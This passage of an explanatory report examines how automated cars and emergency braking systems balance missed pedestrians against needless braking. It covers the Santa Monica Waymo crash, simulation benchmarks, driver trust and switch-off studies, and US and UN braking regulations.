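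Zoox also recalled cars for problems other than prediction. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers the risk that a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers cars that crossed lane lines near junctions.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV ahead of it. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

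Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car began braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the modeled driver would have.

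The comparison is probably fair as a measure of reaction, and reacting faster clearly helped the girl. But it assumes the modelled human was also travelling at 17 mph past a line of stopped cars beside a school, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one.

Driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the crash, based on Waymo's own figures, while faster reactions only made it less severe. With the same braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds, which here was 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping completely from 15 mph requires only 15² = 225, so a car braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. The break-even speed is about 16 mph, though the figures are rounded and the margin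 is thin.

Forecasting the girl's movements could not have helped, because the car could not see her until she came out, which by the same rough calculation was well under a second before impact. But given the place and the hour, the car could have predicted that a child might appear. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions. The base rate of people stepping out was much higher on that street than on most, and the right speed depended on that rate.

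NTSB published a preliminary account on 3 March 2026, when all aspects of the crash were still under investigation and it had not determined a probable cause. It confirmed that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that it braked, but gave no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph rests on Waymo's account. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB, working from school surveillance and vehicle video, described a queue of cars at a stop sign. The difference matters in judging how cautious the car should have been, because a driver might expect children to get out of double-parked cars outside a school more than out of cars waiting in traffic.

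### From cases to crash rates

A list of crashes that led to recalls and inquiries cannot show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. That comparison requires the number of crashes, the distance driven, and the rate at which people crash on the same streets. The recall filings by Cruise and Waymo count vehicles, and in one case left turns, but do not give mileage.

The Department of Transportation's figure of about 63,000 pedestrian crashes a year, over the nearly 3 trillion miles that American light vehicles drive, is roughly one crash every 45 million miles. A driverless fleet that had never hit a pedestrian would have to drive some 130 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it did better than this national average. Robotaxis work in cities, where cars meet many more people on foot, so the fair human benchmark is a higher crash rate. A fleet could show an improvement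 over that rate in fewer miles, but someone has to estimate the rate for the same streets and times of day.

Rear-end crashes are more common, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. They need to be counted separately because in most of those described above, someone else ran into the driverless car. A fleet that braked at every uncertain prediction could hit very few pedestrians but be rear-ended often. Neither a single total nor a count of only the crashes in which the driverless car was the striking vehicle would show this. Of the 37 incidents involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle hit the test car in 33.

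Differences in reporting also make the comparison harder. American operators have to report crashes involving their automated vehicles to NHTSA, including minor ones like the Santa Monica crash, in which the child did not need an ambulance. When a human driver causes a crash that minor, the police may never hear of it. Comparing a fleet's complete record with police reports therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is, and researchers who correct for this have to estimate how many crashes went unreported.

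### Simulated pedestrians

Simulation can expose driving software to crowds of careless pedestrians, which are rare on real streets. The benchmark *HABIT* places recorded human movements, such as walking, hesitating and running, in a traffic simulator, and makes some pedestrians start crossing as the car approaches. *HABIT* tested three driving agents, which are networks that turn sensor data directly into driving, and then ran one of them, InterFuser, on two special versions of the test. The injury column shows the average chance of serious injury in a collision.

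| Agent and test | Collisions per km | Brakings with nobody crossing | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 33% | 11% |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12% | 13% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | Not measured | 12% |
| InterFuser, everyone standing still | 0.16 | 64% | 8% |
| InterFuser, everyone crossing from the left | 8.35 | 9% | 12% |

The collision rates are weak evidence of how often these systems would hit people on real streets, because the test puts 20 active pedestrians on each route and times some of their crossings to the car's arrival. TransFuser hit someone every 135 m under these conditions. The rates are more useful for comparison with the simulator's standard test, where pedestrians follow simple scripts and InterFuser had no collisions. Many of the collisions in the harder test were probably slow, since the average chance of serious injury corresponds to an impact at roughly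 15 km/h on the benchmark's own injury curve, which probably overstates the risk.

InterFuser braked needlessly more often than TransFuser and hit fewer people, which fits the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed harms. The two special tests suggest that changing the threshold would not be enough. When nobody crossed, InterFuser kept stopping for people standing still, once for 12 s. When everyone crossed from the left, it braked late because it kept forecasting movement in the opposite direction. Its training data contained mostly pedestrians crossing from the right. Lowering its threshold would have caused more long stops without correcting the direction of its forecasts.

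In the test where everyone stood still, any braking for a pedestrian was needless, so the 36% of brakings not counted as needless were presumably for traffic or signals. If so, the needless share of brakings for pedestrians alone must be higher than the table shows.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a situation close to the one in Santa Monica. They inserted parked vehicles into reconstructions of real streets and had pedestrians step out from behind them 1.1 to 2 s before the car would arrive. They tested networks that take in images and text and output a driving plan. One of these, ReCogDrive, planned a collision-free path in 39% of the scenarios, and in 76% after five rounds of extra training that concentrated on the timings it failed most often.

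Each training scene had a matching scene with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, to teach the network when not to brake. With the matching scenes included, needless braking in the test stayed at or below 1.3%. Without them, the collision-free share rose to 94%, but only because the network braked indiscriminately.

The trained networks improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle, and braked hardly any harder than before once the pedestrian appeared. In a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five runs after the training and one of five before it. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

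## How do people respond to a system that errs?

Drivers who get many needless warnings may react late to a real one or switch the system off. Drivers who trust a system too much may watch the road less, and pedestrians who expect a car to yield may step out in front of it more often. These effects can be large in laboratory experiments but are smaller or less certain in daily use. They matter for the intervention threshold because the earlier calculation counted only the immediate harm of a needless stop.

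Suppose AEB would prevent one collision at 50 km/h for every 20 cars over the cars' remaining lives. If a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and that collision does 200, AEB prevents 10 units of harm per car. If one needless stop in 50 led the driver to switch AEB off permanently, the expected harm per needless stop would be 1 + 10/50 = 1.2 units, and the threshold for braking would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%. If one in five did, the harm would be 3 units and the threshold 1.5%. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the threshold should rise only slightly unless drivers readily switch AEB off.

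### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A perfectly rational person would base compliance on the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range (a failure), which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.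 Students with a faulty alarm knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well students told failures from normal readings.

| Alarm | Time to respond to a failure | Time to respond when the alarm was right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

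The students with many false alarms still responded to 93% of the real ones, but about 1.3 s later than those with a perfect alarm, probably because they had learned to check the gauge first. A car at 50 km/h covers 18 m in 1.3 s. The students with many misses responded at once when the alarm sounded. They also watched the gauge themselves and found 95% of the failures the alarm missed. The gap in d′ between the two faulty alarms was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large.

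False alarms also reduced reliance. The students who got false alarms followed the target worse even before any alarm sounded, although their alarm never missed a failure. Their tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm missed many failures and between 98 and 131 for those with a perfect alarm or no alarm. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

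The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about eight students. Real failures also occurred in half of all trials, far more often than in driving, where almost every alarm is false. Compliance matters for a warning, but a car that brakes by itself doesn't need the driver's agreement, though the driver can override the braking system or switch it off.

### Needless alarms that make sense

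A driver may find an alarm needless and still see what caused it. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared such alarms with random ones. In a simulator, 64 drivers covered about 16 miles and met five real dangers and 12 harmless events, such as a parking car adjusting its position. One group got no warnings, and another got warnings only for the five dangers. The other two groups got those five warnings plus 12 false alarms, which came at the harmless events for one group and at moments when nothing was happening for the other.

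| Extra warnings | Braked in response | Average loss of speed | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.3 |
| 12 at harmless events | 82% | 12 km/h | 3.8 |
| 12 at random | 35% | 1 km/h | 2.5 |

Trust doesn't explain all of the difference in braking, because the harmless events gave drivers something to brake for, and drivers without a warning also braked at them, though less often. The responses to the real dangers are more informative. Drivers who had received warnings at harmless events braked more often than any other group, including those who had received only correct warnings. Drivers who had received random warnings slowed less and swerved more. The type of system explained about 35% of the variation in how much drivers slowed, after setting aside other factors (a partial η² of 0.35), and 20% of the variation in trust.

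Lees and Lee did not find an effect on safety itself. Collisions were rare and spread evenly across the groups, and all the groups responded alike when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive. Distracted drivers who got even random warnings lifted off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers who got none. The alarms also came about a hundred times as often as in a road test the paper cites, where drivers got one warning every 100 miles.

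The distinction favours acting on forecasts of what people will do. If a car slows for someone standing at the kerb, the driver can see the person and understand why. A driver can't see a reason for braking at a shadow or an overhead sign. Drivers could therefore put up with one system for longer than another that has the same false-alarm rate. In the truck study by Grove and colleagues, nearly all of one maker's needless brakings were for a real vehicle, while most of the other's were for no real obstacle.

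### Crying wolf outside the laboratory

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore real alarms, or respond to them late, after too many false ones. Air traffic control software alerts controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and many of these alerts are false. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 such alerts and found that 45% were false, with the rate ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers responded later. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

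The controllers differed from the students in ways that could explain this. They could see the aircraft on their own displays, and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. They could also see why an alert about two converging aircraft had sounded, even if it proved needless. A controller's lack of response to an alert is therefore poor evidence of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief.

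A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and none had a false-alert rate near the 97% that reviewers found for stationary-object warnings in the truck study. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) argues that controllers might come to disregard alerts if false ones were frequent and sounded the same as other alarms. The field evidence shows that experts who can check the danger for themselves can cope with an alert that is wrong about half the time, but it does not show that false alarms are harmless however frequent they are.

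### Switching the system off

Estimates of how many drivers switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) range from 5% to 34%, depending largely on whom researchers study and how. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2024), Cox, Reagan and Cicchino had observers check the settings of 2,384 cars brought in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. Other estimates come from surveys of drivers. The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists, commissioned by a dealership group. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, covers more than 500 truck drivers.

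| Source | Method | AEB off | Lane system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, US, 2023 | Observed settings | 7% | 13% |
| Which?, UK, 2025 | Survey, off at least sometimes | 34% | 42% |
| Carscoops, UK, 2026 | Survey | 21% | 18% |
| ETSC, German truck drivers, 2026 | Survey | 5% | 56% |

The observed settings are the best evidence of what drivers do, though they come from one American city and from owners who use dealerships. The 7% comes from only 293 cars, because most newer models either don't let drivers switch AEB off or switch it back on at the next start. The share would be lower across all cars. The British surveys probably overstate how many drivers switch systems off, since some people may count a single occasion or confuse one system with another. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) tested 3,466 American drivers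 on cruise control and lane-centring, and found their understanding "moderate but incomplete".

In most of these figures, drivers leave on the systems that rarely act and switch off those that often interrupt them. The German truck drivers were 11 times as likely to disable lane-keeping as emergency braking, and 53% found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. In the American cars, only 14% of the audible speed warnings were switched on.

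Design also affects whether drivers keep a system on. Observers found lane systems on in 51% of cars in 2016 and 87% in 2023. The two samples contained different mixes of brands, but use also rose or stayed high at each of the four makers in both studies. Over that period, makers largely replaced plain warnings with systems that also steer the car back into its lane, and many moved the off switch into a menu. Systems with the switch in a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, so some drivers may leave the system on because turning it off is inconvenient.

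The 49% reduction in rear-end crashes that PARTS measured already includes cars whose drivers had switched AEB off. If 7% of drivers had done so, and they were otherwise typical, AEB would prevent about 53% of such crashes in the cars where it was on. If 21% had, it would prevent about 62%. In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, says a car that intervenes sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive".

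### Trusting it too much

Drivers may rely on a system that rarely errs to watch the road for them. *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, a simulator study by Maltz and Shinar with 43 participants, found that distracted drivers responded to a less reliable system's alarms by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. More reliable systems led them to rely too much on the warnings.

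Lees and Lee looked for the same problem and did not find it. Drivers with a warning system did not spend more time on a distracting touch-screen task than drivers without one. But only half of the 64 drivers were given that task, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

PARTS's crash counts include the effects of any lost attention, so even if drivers with AEB watch the road less closely, the system still halves rear-end crashes overall. The evidence is less reassuring for pedestrians, because pedestrian AEB prevents only about 9% of crashes and a small loss of attention could cancel much of its benefit. The crash data can't separate the benefit of automatic braking from the effect of lost attention. Lost attention is most dangerous when the car does nearly all the driving, as with the distracted operator in Tempe.

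### Pedestrians who expect the car to yield

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that self-driving cars would change who gives way. His Planetizen summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If they know a car will stop whenever it has room to, they can cross with impunity.

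Stepping out in front of a car is worthwhile for a pedestrian if the time saved outweighs the harm of being hit multiplied by the chance that the car fails to stop. Suppose stepping out saves 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would give up 10 million seconds, about four months, to avoid being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the car fails to stop less than once in a million times. Few pedestrians would trust an unknown human driver to be that reliable.

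The argument requires that pedestrians can recognise self-driving cars and that those cars always yield. Recognising them will be hard while most cars have human drivers, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. Current robotaxis also don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo wants its cars to be somewhat assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable.

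*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) summarises two field studies with conflicting findings on how pedestrians respond to driverless cars. In a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that appeared to have no driver, but they were more cautious if it drove aggressively. In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues found no discernible difference in how people behaved around driverless and human-driven cars.

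Surveys suggest more clearly that pedestrians would cross more boldly. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 153 people said how they would respond to a driverless car with and without a display that communicates with pedestrians. The share who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% (one person) without the display to 8.5% (13 people) with it. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do in traffic.

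In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps. The vehicle became more likely to yield as the two got closer, but there was always some chance that it would go first. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. This figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close.

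The pedestrians in all three emergency stops said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the human operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Millard-Ball predicted this behaviour from people who are sure a vehicle will stop. In the model that best fitted everyone's choices, a collision was only as bad as losing 3 s, which makes sense for a vehicle that could hardly hurt them.

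In the model, keeping a small chance of not yielding also lets cars get through crowds that would otherwise block them forever. A protective system can't sensibly threaten the people it protects with a collision. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people may be enough to deter them, but this would be dangerous at ordinary traffic speeds.

### A base rate that moves

If more people step out because cars yield, the base rate rises after engineers have set the system's cut-off. The threshold stays at 0.5%, but a pedestrian with the same score is now more likely to step out. The table uses the same crossing predictor, with a d′ of 1.16, and again assumes that the car hits everyone who steps out unless it brakes.

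| Share who step out | Cut-off | People hit per 10,000 | Needless stops per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Best for 0.1% | 8 | 246 |
| 0.5% | Unchanged | 40 | 245 |
| 0.5% | Best for 0.5% | 14 | 2,810 |

With the new cut-off, the car hits 14 people, a fifth as many as with the old one, but it stops needlessly 11 times as often. Seeing those extra stops could encourage more pedestrians to step out. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reports that pedestrians are more likely to start crossing when a car stops further back, so leaving extra room as a precaution may prompt people to cross. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, argue that automated vehicles should model how their own actions change people's behaviour.

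The table probably exaggerates the danger, because it treats the additional people like those who step out without looking. Someone who crosses because they trust the car to stop has usually seen it and has reason to leave it room to stop. They may also be easier to predict, since they are watching the car and responding to it. The risk is greatest when their trust is misplaced, for example if they mistake a human-driven car for a driverless one or misjudge how quickly a car can stop.

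## How do regulators set the balance?

Regulators mostly set the balance by testing on a track whether a car brakes in time, and they deal with needless braking through recalls. The main rules do not state a probability above which a car should brake. The strictest of them, a US standard from 2024, has eight kinds of test in which the car must avoid a target and only two in which it must not brake hard. In November 2026, the US regulator proposed delaying that standard by two years and asked for data on needless braking.

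### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 will require new cars and light trucks to warn the driver and then brake automatically when a collision is imminent. The Code of Federal Regulations requires automatic emergency braking to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In the track tests, the car must not touch the target.

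| Target | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle braking ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult walking in from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult coming from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
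| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Car makers wanted to pass the tests with five successful runs out of seven, and wanted slow impacts to be allowed. NHTSA (2024) refused both when it issued the rule in May 2024, and wrote that hitting a person is "not acceptable at any speed under any conditions". NHTSA applies that statement only to the tests, so it does not commit the agency to the view that no number of needless stops can outweigh an injury.

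The tests still limit how long a car can wait. In the hardest daytime version of the walking test, the mannequin would be a quarter of the way across the front of the car at impact if the car did not brake. A car 1.8 m wide, travelling at 60 km/h with the 0.2 s delay and 8 m/s² braking of the running example, has to respond 1.24 s before impact to stop in time. At that moment the mannequin is about 1.3 m outside the car's path. A real person walking at the mannequin's speed can stop comfortably within about 60 cm. A system that waited until a person could no longer stop comfortably outside the car's path would hit the mannequin at about 41 km/h.

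The test therefore implies an unwritten threshold. Suppose that 95 of every 100 real people who walk towards the road like this stop before reaching the car's path, and the car can't tell them from the mannequin. To pass the test, the car has to brake when there is a 5% chance that the person will enter its path, and so treat a collision as at least 19 times as bad as a needless stop. A car that recognised the mannequin's steady walk could pass with a much higher threshold for real people.

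None of the tests resembles the running example, in which a person stands 1 m from the car's path and then sets off. The mannequin that crosses from the right starts 4 m from the car's centreline and has been walking for more than a second by the time the car has to brake. A car can therefore pass the tests by assuming that people who are walking will keep walking.

### Two tests for false alarms

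In the first false-alarm test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover roadworks. In the second, it drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart. In both, AEB must add less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. The product-testing group Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

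The limit allows the mildest of the graded responses, such as priming the brakes or easing off. It would rule out partial braking at 4 m/s² and the deceleration in the typical Tesla incident, which worked out at about 3.4 m/s².

Engineers can learn very little from the two tests about how often a car will brake needlessly on the road. Each run covers about 111 m in 5 s, and the car does each test with and without the driver braking, for a total of 444 m. If a car braked needlessly at random once every 1,000 miles, which would be intolerable, the chance of it happening during the tests would be about 1 in 3,600. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes needlessly less than once every 32,000 miles, the rate of noticeable interventions in the Cadillac study, engineers would have to drive about 96,000 miles without it happening once.

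False alarms are more common in some situations than others, and NHTSA chose two that had caused errors in earlier sensors. But the tests take place on a straight, dry track in daylight with nothing overhead, while many of the false warnings in the truck study came from objects overhead or beside a curve. Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car that braked for everyone standing at a kerb could pass both.

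NHTSA called the tests "by no means comprehensive". It considered also requiring carmakers to document how they had guarded against false alarms, or requiring cars to store data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than, say, 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified usually takes camera images, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA adopted neither requirement, saying it can demand a carmaker's data during an investigation. As a result, it will usually see such data only after enough drivers have complained.

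### The automakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for car makers in the United States, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The group predicted that cars meeting the standard would cause new rear-end collisions, because drivers behind would not expect them to brake (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*).

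NHTSA (2024) summarized the petitioners' arguments in its reply that November. The Alliance simulated one version of the hidden-child test and found that a car has to respond within 0.35 s, faster than a human driver behind it could react. Toyota argued that higher test speeds force AEB to act earlier, when no system can determine what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who may change direction and avoid the collision themselves.

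NHTSA called these claims largely speculative because no petitioner had supplied data on how much false braking would increase. The agency had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that cars built to the standard would brake needlessly as often as current ones. It conceded that dropping this assumption would lower the benefits, but thought the costs were unlikely to exceed them because it had estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs.

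That ratio applies to the whole standard, and the margin is much thinner for the requirement to avoid even slow contact. NHTSA estimated that allowing impacts of up to 10 km/h in the pedestrian tests would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death, which it valued at $179 million. If a needless stop costs $100, as in one of the earlier calculations, 1.8 million extra stops a year would cancel the benefit of preventing them. American light vehicles drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so that is one extra stop per 1.7 million miles, about a fiftieth of the rate at which the Cadillacs braked noticeably. The $100 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of avoiding slow impacts with other cars. Still, an increase in needless braking far too small for drivers to notice could decide whether the strictest part of the rule is worthwhile.

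The two sides also disagreed about who should deal with false alarms. The Alliance compared them to the injuries from early, powerful airbags, which were a side effect of NHTSA's standard until the agency changed it. NHTSA answered that those airbags hurt people because the standard required that much force, whereas no test requires a car to brake unnecessarily. It considered false braking a defect for makers to fix, through a recall if necessary.

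Braking earlier produces more false alarms if the sensors and software stay the same, as the Alliance argued, but better ones can let a car brake earlier without more false alarms, as NHTSA expected. NHTSA's best evidence came from one 2023 model that cost less than the average new car. It avoided contact in all but three of the vehicle and pedestrian tests, and in those three it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. But the tests measured only whether the car could stop. Nobody has published how often the same model brakes needlessly on the road, which would be much better evidence about the trade-off.

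### The proposed delay

In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (Saharsky, Jones and Nguyen-Dang, *Petition for Review*, 2025). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA itself proposed to move the deadline for most makers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

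Those results are weaker evidence than they appear. NHTSA dismissed similar failures in 2024 because makers design their systems to pass the tests in force, and no maker had yet designed for these tests. The 2025 models did not have to meet the standard either. Still, the improvement NHTSA had counted on over two years does not seem to have happened, and performance in the dark matters a great deal because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

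NHTSA also asked the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which both sides lacked in 2024. Manufacturers have most of this data and seldom publish it, so the request may not produce much that outsiders can check.

Chase (2026), speaking for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the delay unnecessary. She pointed out that the 2024 rule gave the industry more than five years to comply, nearly three of which remain, and that the same government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

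NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. If that estimate is right, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over the lifetimes of the affected cars. The real figure is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that every car will perform like the best one tested, and makers may improve their systems without a deadline. IIHS reported that nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB, so the delay affects how well AEB works rather than whether a car has it.

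### The UN, China and Euro NCAP

UN Regulation 152 covers AEB in cars and vans in Europe, Japan and many other places. It allows more collisions in its tests than the US standard does. Seiniger (2021), a German road-safety researcher, explained that such rules are cautious because AEB can't reliably know what the driver intends, usually doesn't see the whole scene, and can endanger other traffic if it intervenes falsely. By his account, it becomes safe to brake once the driver can no longer steer clear, and systems typically act one to two seconds before the calculated crash.

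The regulation also covers more kinds of false alarm, including curves and turning vehicles as well as a drive between stationary vehicles. NHTSA agreed that the curve and turning scenarios were realistic but left them out of its own standard. The scenarios are in an annex on assessing the safety of the car's electronics, which countries voted 37 to 0 to strengthen, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2021), a site that tracks vehicle rules. A car maker could still tune its software to the listed scenarios, but it also has to explain the system's design to the authority that approves the car, which is harder to prepare for than two known tests.

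European governments are still dissatisfied. At a UN meeting in September 2025, France raised a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports of false braking made to its market surveillance authority (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025). The car makers' representative replied that drivers can override unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city. At the same meeting, Germany proposed work on detecting pedestrians at night (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*, 2025), which would make AEB act more often. A group co-led by Japan has been working on a revision since early 2026 and will have to reconcile France's concern about false braking with Germany's proposal.

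Australia has proposed simplifying the rule that a warning must come 0.8 s before the car brakes, and the industry agrees with dropping the 0.8 s, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026). This change would favour earlier braking. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 m in 0.8 s and needs only 15 m to stop.

China is replacing its voluntary AEB standard with a mandatory one, GB 39901, due to apply to new light vehicles from 2028. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for buyers, has no legal force but strongly influences what makers install. In comments on the American rule, made before Euro NCAP introduced new protocols for 2026, an industry group said that Euro NCAP did not test for false activation because makers could program a car to pass any specific test. That is true, but makers could do the same with tests that require braking. Testing only for braking gives makers a reason to lower the threshold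 for braking, and only customers' complaints and the fear of a recall give them a reason to raise it.

### The competent and careful driver

Rules for automated driving compare the car with a human. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided, and its guidance includes a model of that driver:

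| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices that another car is moving over | When it is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| Moves to the brake | 0.75 s |
| Reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s |

Of these rules, the one in the first row comes closest to setting an explicit threshold for prediction. The model driver ignores movements smaller than the limit as ordinary wandering, so the limit balances false alarms against late reactions. It is set in metres rather than as a probability.

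The regulation also has a formula for cars that cut in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed in m/s, and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 s, or a gap of 8.7 m. The system does not have to avoid a car that cuts in closer than that.

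This driver would be a poor benchmark for the pedestrian in the running example. It starts to brake 1.15 s after noticing the danger, but the person reaches the car's path after 0.71 s. The driver would hit them at the full 50 km/h, so an automated car that hit them at 32 km/h would look excellent. The model was written for motorways, where people seldom step out, but the problem would arise on any street, because a computer can easily react faster than a human and still drive too fast past a kerb. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash had the same limitation.

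Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader test. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but gives no reaction times. British courts already judge careless driving against a competent and careful driver, and that standard covers speed and anticipation as well as reactions. A car that braked instantly could therefore still fail the test if it should have slowed earlier. Compliance is also harder to test, since engineers and judges may disagree about how slowly a careful driver would pass a particular kerb.

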